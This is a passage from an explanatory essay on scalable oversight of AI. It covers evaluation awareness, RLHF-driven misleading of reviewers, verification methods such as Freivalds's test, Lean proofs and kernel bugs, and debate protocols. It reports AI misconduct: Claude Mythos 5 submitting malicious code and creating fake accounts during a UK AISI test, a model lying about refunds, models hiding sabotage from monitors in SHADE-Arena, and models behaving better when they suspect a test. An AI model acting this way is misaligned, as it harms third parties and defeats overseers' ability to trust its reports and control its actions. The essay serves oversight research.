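But the missing remarks about being tested explained only 4–10% of the drop in refusals. The same neurons also pushed the model towards refusing, whether or not it mentioned a test. When the researchers held the neurons steady but preserved that push, about half of the lost refusals returned. An experiment that suppresses test awareness may therefore weaken refusal directly, and so exaggerate how much the model's good behaviour depends on recognising the test.

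*Evaluation awareness in language models has limited effect on behaviour* (Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, 2026) found that inserting or removing remarks about being in a test had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models, according to Donnelly and colleagues. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' finding that the remarks themselves matter little. It is harder to reconcile with the OpenAI and Apollo result, but that result concerned different models, and covert actions rather than answers to questions.

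Knecht and colleagues' experiment cannot rule out an effect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues cite another study, by Deckenbach and colleagues, which found that models may behave more safely after learning how evaluations work, even if they never mention an evaluation. Awareness of being tested probably changes what some models do in some situations, but researchers can't yet predict how much, and a model's remarks about being tested are a poor guide to the size of the effect.

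This uncertainty matters because an average score cannot show whether a model behaves differently in tests and in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. One always behaves well in tests and never in real use, while the other behaves well half the time in both. If half of the cases come from tests and half from real use, both models score 50%. In another of their examples, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below a limit of 10%. If testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%.

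A model can behave differently in tests and in use without being aware that it is being tested. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. Even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers to questions on topics such as self-interest looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice. When Kaplan switched off the model's reasoning, its answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose. The reasoning was about as well behaved as the answers, so it had not concealed bad intentions. But if a company tests a model with reasoning on and then turns reasoning off to save money, the model it uses may behave quite differently from the one it tested.

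### Apollo's test of Claude Opus 4.6

In January 2026, Apollo Research got access to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and to another version two days later. According to a summary in the system card, which Apollo helped write and endorsed, preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment "without substantial further experiments", which it expected to take significant time. It gave no formal assessment and said that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

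UK AISI had found that the same model mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of interactions. The two organisations used different scenarios, and Apollo's may have been easier to recognise as tests, so a single figure for a model's test awareness would be misleading. The institute reported results after three working days of testing, but warned that evaluation awareness complicated them and that a model might wait to misbehave until it was in a setting where it was highly confident that nobody would catch it.

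Apollo's decision seems right for the result it had. A model that behaves well in a test it has recognised may be well behaved in general or only when tested, and a clean report would have looked much the same in either case. Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a failure, because a model that misbehaves even when it knows it is being watched has at least shown that it can misbehave.

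Testing also takes longer when a model can recognise tests. Apollo could have run the further experiments with more time, but Anthropic released the model without them. A developer in a hurry may only have time for tests that its model can recognise.

### The UK institute's July incident

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems during a routine cybersecurity test, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. One of the models involved was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

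In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that when the news broke in August, the institute's researchers did not yet know at what point the model had understood that its actions were real.

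To find out, the institute replayed the episode in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, as it had in the original incident, that its targets were simulated people, and that its reasons were invalid. The model also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Telling it the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks.

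If the model had attacked because it thought nobody real was involved, this information should have made it stop. The remark about simulation looks more like an excuse than a cause, although the model may not have believed the researchers. Either way, someone monitoring the model's reasoning might have accepted the explanation and let the attack go ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model states in its reasoning that the situation is simulated.

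Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. Anthropic's training may have improved, in which case the newer models would also attack less in real use. Or the models may have attacked less because they recognised the test, in which case they might be as dangerous as Mythos 5 when they do not suspect one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right.

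Both views have some support. The newer models' remarks are what we would expect if awareness of being tested caused their restraint. But Mythos 5 also thought it was in a simulation, and it attacked. A remark about being in a test may reflect a belief that nobody real will suffer, which can encourage a model to misbehave, or a belief that somebody is grading it, which can discourage misbehavior. Mythos 5's remarks also seem to have had little influence on its actions, and the same could be true of the newer models.

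Comparing runs where a newer model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't would help only a little, because the model may notice a test without mentioning it. Until somebody can separate the two explanations, the lower attack rate is weak evidence that the newer models are safer in real use.

### Shaping answers to the reviewer

A model can learn to mislead reviewers without recognising tests or intending to deceive anyone. Companies commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to approve of. If reviewers cannot tell a good answer from one that merely looks good, the training rewards both.

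Suppose half of a model's wrong answers contain obvious errors and half contain subtle ones, and reviewers approve 10% of the obvious kind and 70% of the subtle kind, or 40% overall. If training makes each kind more common in proportion to how often reviewers approve it, the subtle kind will soon make up seven eighths of the wrong answers, and reviewers will approve 62.5% of them overall. The approval rate rises because more of the errors are the kind reviewers tend to miss, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

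Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people a few minutes per question to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. On programming problems, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The training made the model better at convincing the evaluators but no better at solving the problems. Some of its faulty programs passed every check the evaluators thought to run.

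Wen and colleagues could measure this only because they already knew the right answers. A company that looked at approval alone would have concluded that the model had improved. The models in the experiment are long out of date and the evaluators were short of time, so we can infer little from the exact figures about a careful review of a current model. The incentive remains wherever training rewards approval, and it gets stronger as the work becomes harder to check.

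Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion directly in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. They had people take a quiz while chatting with a persuader, either another person or an AI. Both the quiz takers and the human persuaders could earn money for doing well. The AI was better than the human persuaders at steering people towards both correct and incorrect answers, and quiz scores rose when it argued for the truth and fell when it did not. Quiz takers could therefore infer little from how well the AI argued about whether it was right, and a judge who listens to AI systems debate could have the same problem.

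*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) studied what makes AI persuasive by having nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27%. Both had much larger effects than tailoring arguments to the individual. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

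The finding about accuracy matters for review because the most persuasive models changed people's minds largely by giving them a lot of information. A reviewer who asks for more evidence may get more claims than anyone has time to check, and a larger share of them may be false. However, judging a piece of work is different from forming a political opinion, and a professional reviewer may be harder to sway than a member of the public.

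Models also adjust their answers to cues about what a person wants to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by UK AISI in which sycophancy differed by 24 percentage points on the institute's scale, depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question. A reviewer can apply this by asking a model whether its code is safe without first saying that the code looks fine. The problem varies between models, and Opus 4.6's sycophancy stayed near zero in Anthropic's own tests.

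Sometimes the model leaves something out. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending machine business and told it that only its final bank balance would count. The model promised a customer a $3.50 refund and did not send it. In its reasoning, which the system card quotes, it considered telling her that the payment had gone through, rejected this as dishonest, and thought about not replying. It then went back and forth about whether to send the money. Elsewhere in the simulation, it lied to customers about refunds.

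Anthropic has also measured how well a model can hide misconduct from a reviewer when told to do so. In the SHADE-Arena tests, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. The monitor in this case was an older and weaker model. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 26% of the time.

When the monitor could read its reasoning, Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18% of attempts, significantly more often than earlier models. With extended reasoning turned off, it succeeded in 16%, less often than its predecessors. Earlier models had done better with extended reasoning off, and Opus 4.6 did not improve in that setting, so Anthropic concluded that the risk of successful sabotage had not increased since Opus 4.5. In a third, less realistic setting, where the model could plan in a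 scratchpad hidden from the monitor, Opus 4.6 succeeded 46% of the time, about as often as Opus 4.5. The model was asked to attempt the side task in these tests, so the results don't measure how often it would try unprompted.

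## Checking work the reviewer could not have done

Models can learn to write wrong answers that people approve, but some tests catch wrong answers no matter how cleverly they were chosen. A few of these tests take much less work than the task itself, so a weak reviewer can use them to check a much stronger delegate's work.

### Checking a matrix product

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers), A and B, takes about n³ steps by the method taught in school. Suppose a delegate reports that the product is C. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check this in 1977. The reviewer picks a random list of n zeros and ones (a vector), multiplies B by it, then multiplies A by the result. The reviewer also multiplies C by the same vector and compares the two answers. Each of these three multiplications takes only about n² steps.

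If C is correct, the answers always match. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the delegate reports 51 instead of 50.

| Random vector | A times (B times the vector) | C times the vector | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
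| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

The test misses an error at most half the time. If C has an error in some column, switching the matching entry of the vector from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two answers, so at least one of the two vectors gives a nonzero difference and catches the error. After 20 independent trials, the chance of missing it is at most 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the school method takes about a trillion steps and the 20 trials take about six billion.

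Faster methods of multiplication exist. Many researchers expected the best possible one to take barely more than n² steps, which would have made multiplying about as easy as checking, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, reports that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the best possible method takes about n^2.25 steps. At 10,000 rows, n^2.25 is ten times n², and the ratio doubles whenever n grows sixteenfold. The proof covers methods built from ordinary arithmetic, but no one has proved the same bound for methods that manipulate individual bits.

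Freivalds's guarantee holds for every possible wrong answer, even from a delegate that knows how the test works, as long as the delegate doesn't know the vector before it answers. If it knew that the vector would be (1, 0), it could put any numbers in the second column and still pass. Choosing the vector with fair coin flips keeps it unpredictable, even to a delegate that can predict people's questions.

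### Questioning an all-powerful prover

A reviewer who can also ask follow-up questions can check much harder claims. In an interactive proof, a "verifier" with limited computing time questions an untrusted "prover" with unlimited computing power. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

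In 1990, Adi Shamir built on a method by Fortnow and others to prove that such proofs exist for every problem in the class PSPACE, and for no others. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an extremely long time. Computer scientists write the result as IP = PSPACE. PSPACE includes everything a quantum computer could solve quickly, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

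The method behind the theorem is easiest to see in a counting problem. Suppose the prover says how many combinations of true and false satisfy a logical formula. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 combinations, far too many for the verifier to try. The method also works on a tiny formula, "x or y", which three of the four combinations satisfy. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the formula becomes x + y − xy. A dishonest prover says the count is four.

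1. The verifier asks for the total over both values of y, as an expression in x. The correct reply is x + 1, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to only 3. To support its claim, the prover sends 2x + 1, whose values add up to 4.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 7. The prover's expression gives 15, so the prover now has to defend 15 as the total for x = 7. The correct total is 8.
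3. The verifier asks for an expression in y. The correct one is 7 − 6y, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 8. The prover sends 7 + y, whose values add up to 15.
4. The verifier picks 5 for y. The prover's expression gives 12. The verifier works out x + y − xy for itself, gets −23, and rejects the claim.

After each false reply, the prover must give another, until it gives one that the verifier can check alone. The prover avoids detection only if a false expression and the correct one give the same value at the verifier's random number. Two different straight lines meet at most once. Longer formulas produce curves that can meet more often, but the verifier chooses from a huge range. With 100 variables, curves that meet at most 300 times, and 10^18 numbers to choose from, a dishonest prover succeeds less than once in 33 trillion attempts.

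The verifier could do the last step only because it had the whole formula. The theorem therefore applies to questions stated with complete precision, and most questions about whether a plan is safe are not stated that way. *Open No More* describes a recent result by Adam Bouland and colleagues that shows the same limit mathematically. They constructed a hypothetical black box that both sides can query but not look inside. A quantum computer can answer questions about it that no interactive proof can check.

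The theorem also assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes and has random numbers the prover cannot predict. A judge who hears two competing provers does not need the random numbers. The honest prover needs its enormous computing power too. For a formula with 100 variables, the obvious way to answer the verifier's first question is to add up about 10^30 cases. A real AI, however capable, might know that a claim is true but be unable to answer the verifier's questions about it.

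### Proofs a computer can check

A formal proof gives similar protection without the conversation. Its author writes it in a programming language such as Lean, in steps small enough for a program called the kernel to check that each one follows from the rules. The result of the check doesn't depend on how intelligent, honest or eloquent the author is.

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve 3-SAT with n variables grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. The AI found a method whose time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c above zero. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof but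 that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false.

He was right to accept it. OpenAI had published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, Anthropic had released its own proof, and two outside researchers had posted simpler versions that specialists could read. The simpler versions also mean that people's main difficulty was finding the proof rather than understanding it. Some formal proofs are too long for anyone to read. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, according to Ilunga's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 450 days.

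The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". That seems correct, but mathematicians already relied on authority. Fortnow admits in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he gave up on fully understanding the original proofs of some major results in his field and trusted the authors and whoever else had read them. With Lean, anyone who doubts a proof can at least run the check again.

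Checking a proof is different from understanding it. As a student, Fortnow spent many hours on a difficult manuscript until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. A reviewer in this position can be sure that a result is true without knowing what else follows from it.

### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement is the one they wanted. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misstated version passed all six kernel checks without anyone having to prove the conjecture.

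The trick works because Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives zero. Karazoupis replaced "the two primes add up to the target" with a subtraction that had to equal zero. The primes 3 and 3 then pass for a target of 20, because 6 minus 20 gives zero. The same pair passes for every even number from 6 upwards. Karazoupis checked 999,998 targets, and the pair was wrong for all of them except 6.

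Reviewers can limit how much they have to read by using Comparator, a tool that confirms that a proof establishes exactly the statement in a separate file and uses only Lean's standard assumptions. For the matrix result, Maier found that file short and readable, while the paper is 111 pages long. Reading the file also revealed that the formal statement excludes methods that use division, which the paper's theorem allows. It took someone who knew a result from 1973 to say that this difference hardly matters for the exponent. That result shows that removing division leaves the exponent unchanged over infinite number systems.

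A delegate that writes both the statement and the proof has an obvious opportunity to mislead the reviewer. It would be safer for the reviewer to write the statement, or at least to approve it before the delegate starts work. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes the tests that AI-written Lean code needs. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. A month later, nobody had run those tests systematically, and OpenAI had withdrawn three of the papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error.

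The explanation that comes with a proof needs to be checked separately. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. When an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it can change the argument until the kernel accepts it. A theorem with a correct formal statement and a valid formal proof is still true, even if the paper gives a different argument. But a reviewer who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

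### Whether the checker can be fooled

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but only because of a bug in its kernel. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers had a fix one hour after someone reported the bug on 28 July.

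The false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that another programmer had written in a different language. The two programs had unrelated bugs, each of which let the proof pass. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

Human mathematicians make mistakes too, but their mistakes are unlikely to hit a flaw in the proof checker's kernel by chance. An AI that keeps trying until the checker accepts its work is effectively searching for such flaws. Mathematicians were also bound to look closely at a disproof of a famous conjecture, whereas a false step in routine software might go unnoticed.

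Lean's display can also mislead. Ilunga found a bug outside the kernel that made Lean show check marks beside a short, nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. Since October, users have been able to run a proof through the official kernel and four others with one command, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Claude models wrote one of the new kernels, under close human supervision, and proved that it is consistent. A bug in the compiler could still undermine that kernel, so a developer used AI to translate it into a second programming language, whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug.

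The checkers can still be wrong. The official kernel checks the consistency proof, which also rests on the usual assumption that set theory contains no contradictions. But a false proof would now pass only by exploiting a weakness in every checker at once. However many proofs an AI produces, the reviewer needs to trust only a few programs, which experts can study for years.

### What an output can hide

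A correct matrix product is good however the delegate found it, but the quality of some other work depends on how it was produced. Suppose a reviewer asks an AI for an original short story and the AI copies an obscure one. The reviewer could read it carefully and still approve it, because the text doesn't show that it was copied. Plagiarism is a standard example of what the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls the informed oversight problem. An AI may know something about how it produced its work that determines whether the work is good, and the reviewer can't learn this from the output.

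Even a reviewer who is smarter than the AI may be unable to check its work. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) gives the example of an AI that has to fill in part of a difficult Sudoku. The AI solves the whole puzzle but hands over only some of the numbers. A reviewer who also solves the puzzle may find a different solution, and so still not know whether the AI's numbers belong to a valid one.

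The AI can settle the Sudoku question by showing its full solution, and the reviewer can reward it for doing so. A harder example is a picture of a cat that must not contain a hidden message. Anyone who knows how to extract the message can prove that the picture is bad, but the AI has no short way to prove that a clean picture is clean. A commenter on Arbital's copy of the article, *Informed oversight*, points out this difference and asks how a reviewer could get the AI to reveal evidence against its own work. Plagiarism poses the same problem, since the source text would prove copying but no document would prove that a text is original.

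The reviewer could examine the AI's thinking as well as its output. According to jessicat, this requires understanding something about how the AI's mind works. Reading the AI's written reasoning is only a partial substitute, because models can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the reasons Mythos 5 gave for its attacks were a poor guide to what would stop it from attacking.

### Answer keys written by people

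Reviewers often compare an AI's answer with an expert's. This works well until the AI makes fewer mistakes than the expert. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found that the experts' solutions contained subtle errors and Astra's answers were correct.

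Suppose an answer key is wrong on 5 problems out of 100. If a weak model gets 40 other problems wrong, only 5 of its 45 disagreements with the key come from errors in the key. If a strong model gets just 2 other problems wrong, 5 of its 7 disagreements do. A reviewer who always trusts the key would score the strong model at 93% when the correct score is 98%, and training on those marks would teach the model to repeat the mistakes of the experts who wrote the key.

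The experts could find their errors once they had a reason to look, so review still worked here. But disagreement prompts the second look, so nobody investigates if a model makes the same mistake as the answer key or has learned which mistakes its reviewers tend to make.

The one problem Astra missed suggests a way around unreliable answer keys. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved it either. Chandra and colleagues note that whoever sets this kind of problem knows more than whoever solves it, though the wording of this one was also a little tricky. A reviewer can get the same advantage by starting with an answer and building a problem from it. For example, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors, and be certain of the answer even if they couldn't have factored the product themselves. Such problems measure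 what a model can do, but they provide little evidence about work whose answer nobody knew in advance.

Some work has no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

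The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, give or take about 10 percentage points. Other human researchers agreed an estimated 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 pairs where one person had scored both proposals. Almost all the models' results were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

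A reader of *TASTE* objected that the people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models had used few tokens, so neither had the resources for a considered opinion. Agreement between people was only 53% before the discussions and filtering, so the final figure is also partly a product of selection. A model with much better judgment than the researchers would lose marks every time it disagreed with them, so this kind of benchmark could not identify such a model. That is probably not why today's models score so low, but it will become harder to rule out as they improve. A company that wants AI to choose its safety research has no equivalent of Freivalds's test for checking those choices.

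### Whether checking is easier in general

People who are optimistic about overseeing advanced AI often argue that checking is generally easier than doing. A completed Sudoku takes a few minutes to check and perhaps an hour to solve, and most people can tell whether a joke is funny without being able to write one. In computer science, the best-known version of this idea is the P versus NP question. P is the set of problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the set whose solutions it can check quickly. Most experts think P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) explains that if they were equal, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short formal proof.

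The conjecture that P and NP differ supports the optimists less than it seems to. By definition, NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so even a proof of the conjecture would not show how much useful work is easy to check. A proof that P and NP are equal would also do little harm to a reviewer, since solutions to NP problems would still be easy to check.

Sceptics can point to tasks that are easier to do than to check. jessicat gives an example using a hash function, a formula that scrambles a message into a string of characters and is very hard to reverse. Suppose the task is to produce the scrambled form of any message that begins with 111. A computer can do this instantly, but a reviewer given only the string has no practical way to tell whether the original message began with 111. Similarly, it is easy to write a program, but no general method can determine whether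 an arbitrary program will ever stop running.

The optimists reply, reasonably, that a reviewer does not have to accept any work the AI submits. The AI could hand over the original message with the string, or write only programs that come with a proof that they stop. The dispute is then about how much valuable work an AI can deliver in a form its reviewer can check.

AI is increasing the amount of mathematics that has been formalised. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow set out to explain why results about computing time are so hard to formalise. Even facts too obvious to mention on paper, such as that a computer can combine a few simple operations quickly, take a great deal of Lean code to prove. Between his first draft and publication, OpenAI released a Lean proof of one of the results he had in mind. However, more work of this kind cannot produce a formal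 definition of a good research proposal or a safe company strategy.

The optimists' everyday examples also compare checking and doing for the same person. A reviewer whose delegate is much more capable may not be able to check the work at all. Even a reviewer who can may need longer to check the work than the AI took to do it. OpenAI's models took about three hours on average to produce each of the 722 results released in October, according to Friedman, and a specialist can easily spend longer than that reading one difficult paper.

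Everyday checking also works partly because most mistakes are accidental. An engineer who reviews a colleague's code knows where people usually make mistakes, but that knowledge helps much less if training has favoured the errors reviewers overlook. Freivalds's test and sound proof checkers don't have this weakness. In most other work, a reviewer may search for days and miss a flaw that they could confirm in a minute if somebody pointed it out.

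## Using rival AI systems to help a weaker judge

A reviewer who cannot find the flaws in an AI's work could have a second AI look for them, which is the idea behind debate. In a debate, two AI systems argue about a question, or about work that one of them has produced, and a weaker judge decides which is right. Developers can then train both systems to win. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the easiest way to win.

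Debate would also set a knowledgeable opponent against the AI, as courts do when they let each side call an expert.

### How a debate narrows a question

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how two AI systems might argue about a change to a program that is too long for the judge to read. The proponent defends the change and the critic attacks it. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The proponent traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The critic disputes one step, which calls a software library, and the proponent cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can check which version the company runs without understanding the program.

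Each exchange discards most of the argument. If every claim rests on 99 smaller claims, there are 970,299 claims three levels down, but the judge has to look at only one of them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with limited computing time could in theory settle any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is also the class of problems that a verifier can check by questioning a single prover.

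The proof needs a critic that can tell which of the 99 claims is false. It can assume such a critic because its debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real AI has.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes pointed out that a dishonest proponent could exploit this by breaking an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the critic cannot find the false one, even if both systems know that one of the subclaims must be false. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose naturally in Barnes's experiments.

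For example, a proponent might argue that a reactor is safe because each of its 1,000 components will hold, although the calculation for one component contains a subtle error. The critic may have good general reasons to think the reactor is unsafe but need months to find the error. If it picks a component at random, it has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. The judge cannot take the critic's word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest critic would say the same about a sound design.

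In 2024, Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras proposed making the proponent write out the whole argument in enough detail that a person could judge any part of it. An honest debater can then win without enormous computing power, but the proponent must produce all 970,299 items instead of the few that come up in a debate.

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, avoids this problem by changing the critic's task. The proponent breaks its claim into subclaims, and the critic only estimates how likely each one is to be true. The proponent then picks an estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can find a flaw, the critic wins.

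In the reactor example, the critic could give each component a 99.9% chance of holding. If the components fail independently, the chance that all 1,000 hold is only 37%. The proponent would have to show that one of the 99.9% estimates is unreasonable, which it cannot do if it does not know where the error is.

An honest proponent with a sound reactor might lose in the same way. To win, it needs a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the estimates change slightly. For example, it might argue that the reactor stays safe as long as any 900 of the components hold. The protocol rejects a true claim if the proponent cannot find a stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable.

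The guarantee has other limits. An honest critic wins on average over many questions, but not on every one, and its winning strategy depends on the strategy the proponent has already adopted. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the July 2026 revision.

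### Random checks on a robust argument

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The critic chooses which subclaim to debate, as in 2018, but does so at random.

In their example, an AI has used a statistical assumption in social science research, and everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. The proponent claims that 66 papers meet this condition. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random has about a 1/4 chance of picking a false one, even if it knows nothing about the papers.

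The judge may not be able to assess a whole paper, so the proponent breaks the chosen claim into 99 smaller ones, and the critic picks again. The chance that the critic picks a false claim at all three levels is at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64. The judge then checks the single item at the end. The judge will probably miss the lie in one run, but the chance of missing it in all of n runs is at most (63/64)^n. This limit falls to 5% after about 190 runs, when the judge has checked about 190 of some 970,000 items.

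If the proponent had said that only 50 of the 99 papers supported the assumption, one false claim could overturn the majority. The critic's chance of picking that claim would be 1/50, and three levels like this would take about 374,000 runs. The protocol does not allow such arguments. The critic can show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the proponent then loses immediately.

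Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with fractional block sensitivity (ρ), a quantity from computer science. The critic gives each subclaim a weight, and the weights must add up to at least 1 in every set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion. The smallest total weight that meets this condition is ρ. When the proponent claims 66 papers out of 99, it takes 17 reversals to overturn the majority, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 4. When the proponent claims 50, each gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. The critic picks subclaims in proportion to their weights and catches a lie over d levels with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d.

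This guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate. It holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. The critic also only needs to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, not which are false. If the conclusion follows from the subclaims by a rule as simple as a majority vote, the reviewer's own software could do the critic's job.

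### The least a judge has to check

Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better under the same conditions. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the items at the bottom are all different, a checker that is wrong with probability at most ε needs at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

human judgements. With ρ at 4, three levels and a 5% error rate, that is 58 judgements, so the 190 in the example is a little over three times the minimum. The bound holds even if the checker can see the whole tree and has an honest critic to help. Each extra level multiplies the minimum by four.

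The proof treats human judgement as a black box, so the checker can ask for a verdict on an item but cannot use any knowledge of how people reach their verdicts. Single-prover proofs get around this kind of limit because the verifier can work directly with the whole formula. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could work with human judgement in this way, but suggest that relaxing the black-box assumption differently might lead to better protocols.

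The black box is also always right, which no human judge is. In the example, an honest proponent never loses, so a single loss proves that the proponent has made a false claim. But with a judge who gets 5% of items wrong at random, an honest proponent would lose nine or ten of the 190 runs, and a dishonest proponent might lose only about twelve. The judge would need about 3,000 runs to tell them apart reliably, and more if the dishonest proponent put its false claims where it expected the judge to make mistakes.

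### Experiments with human judges

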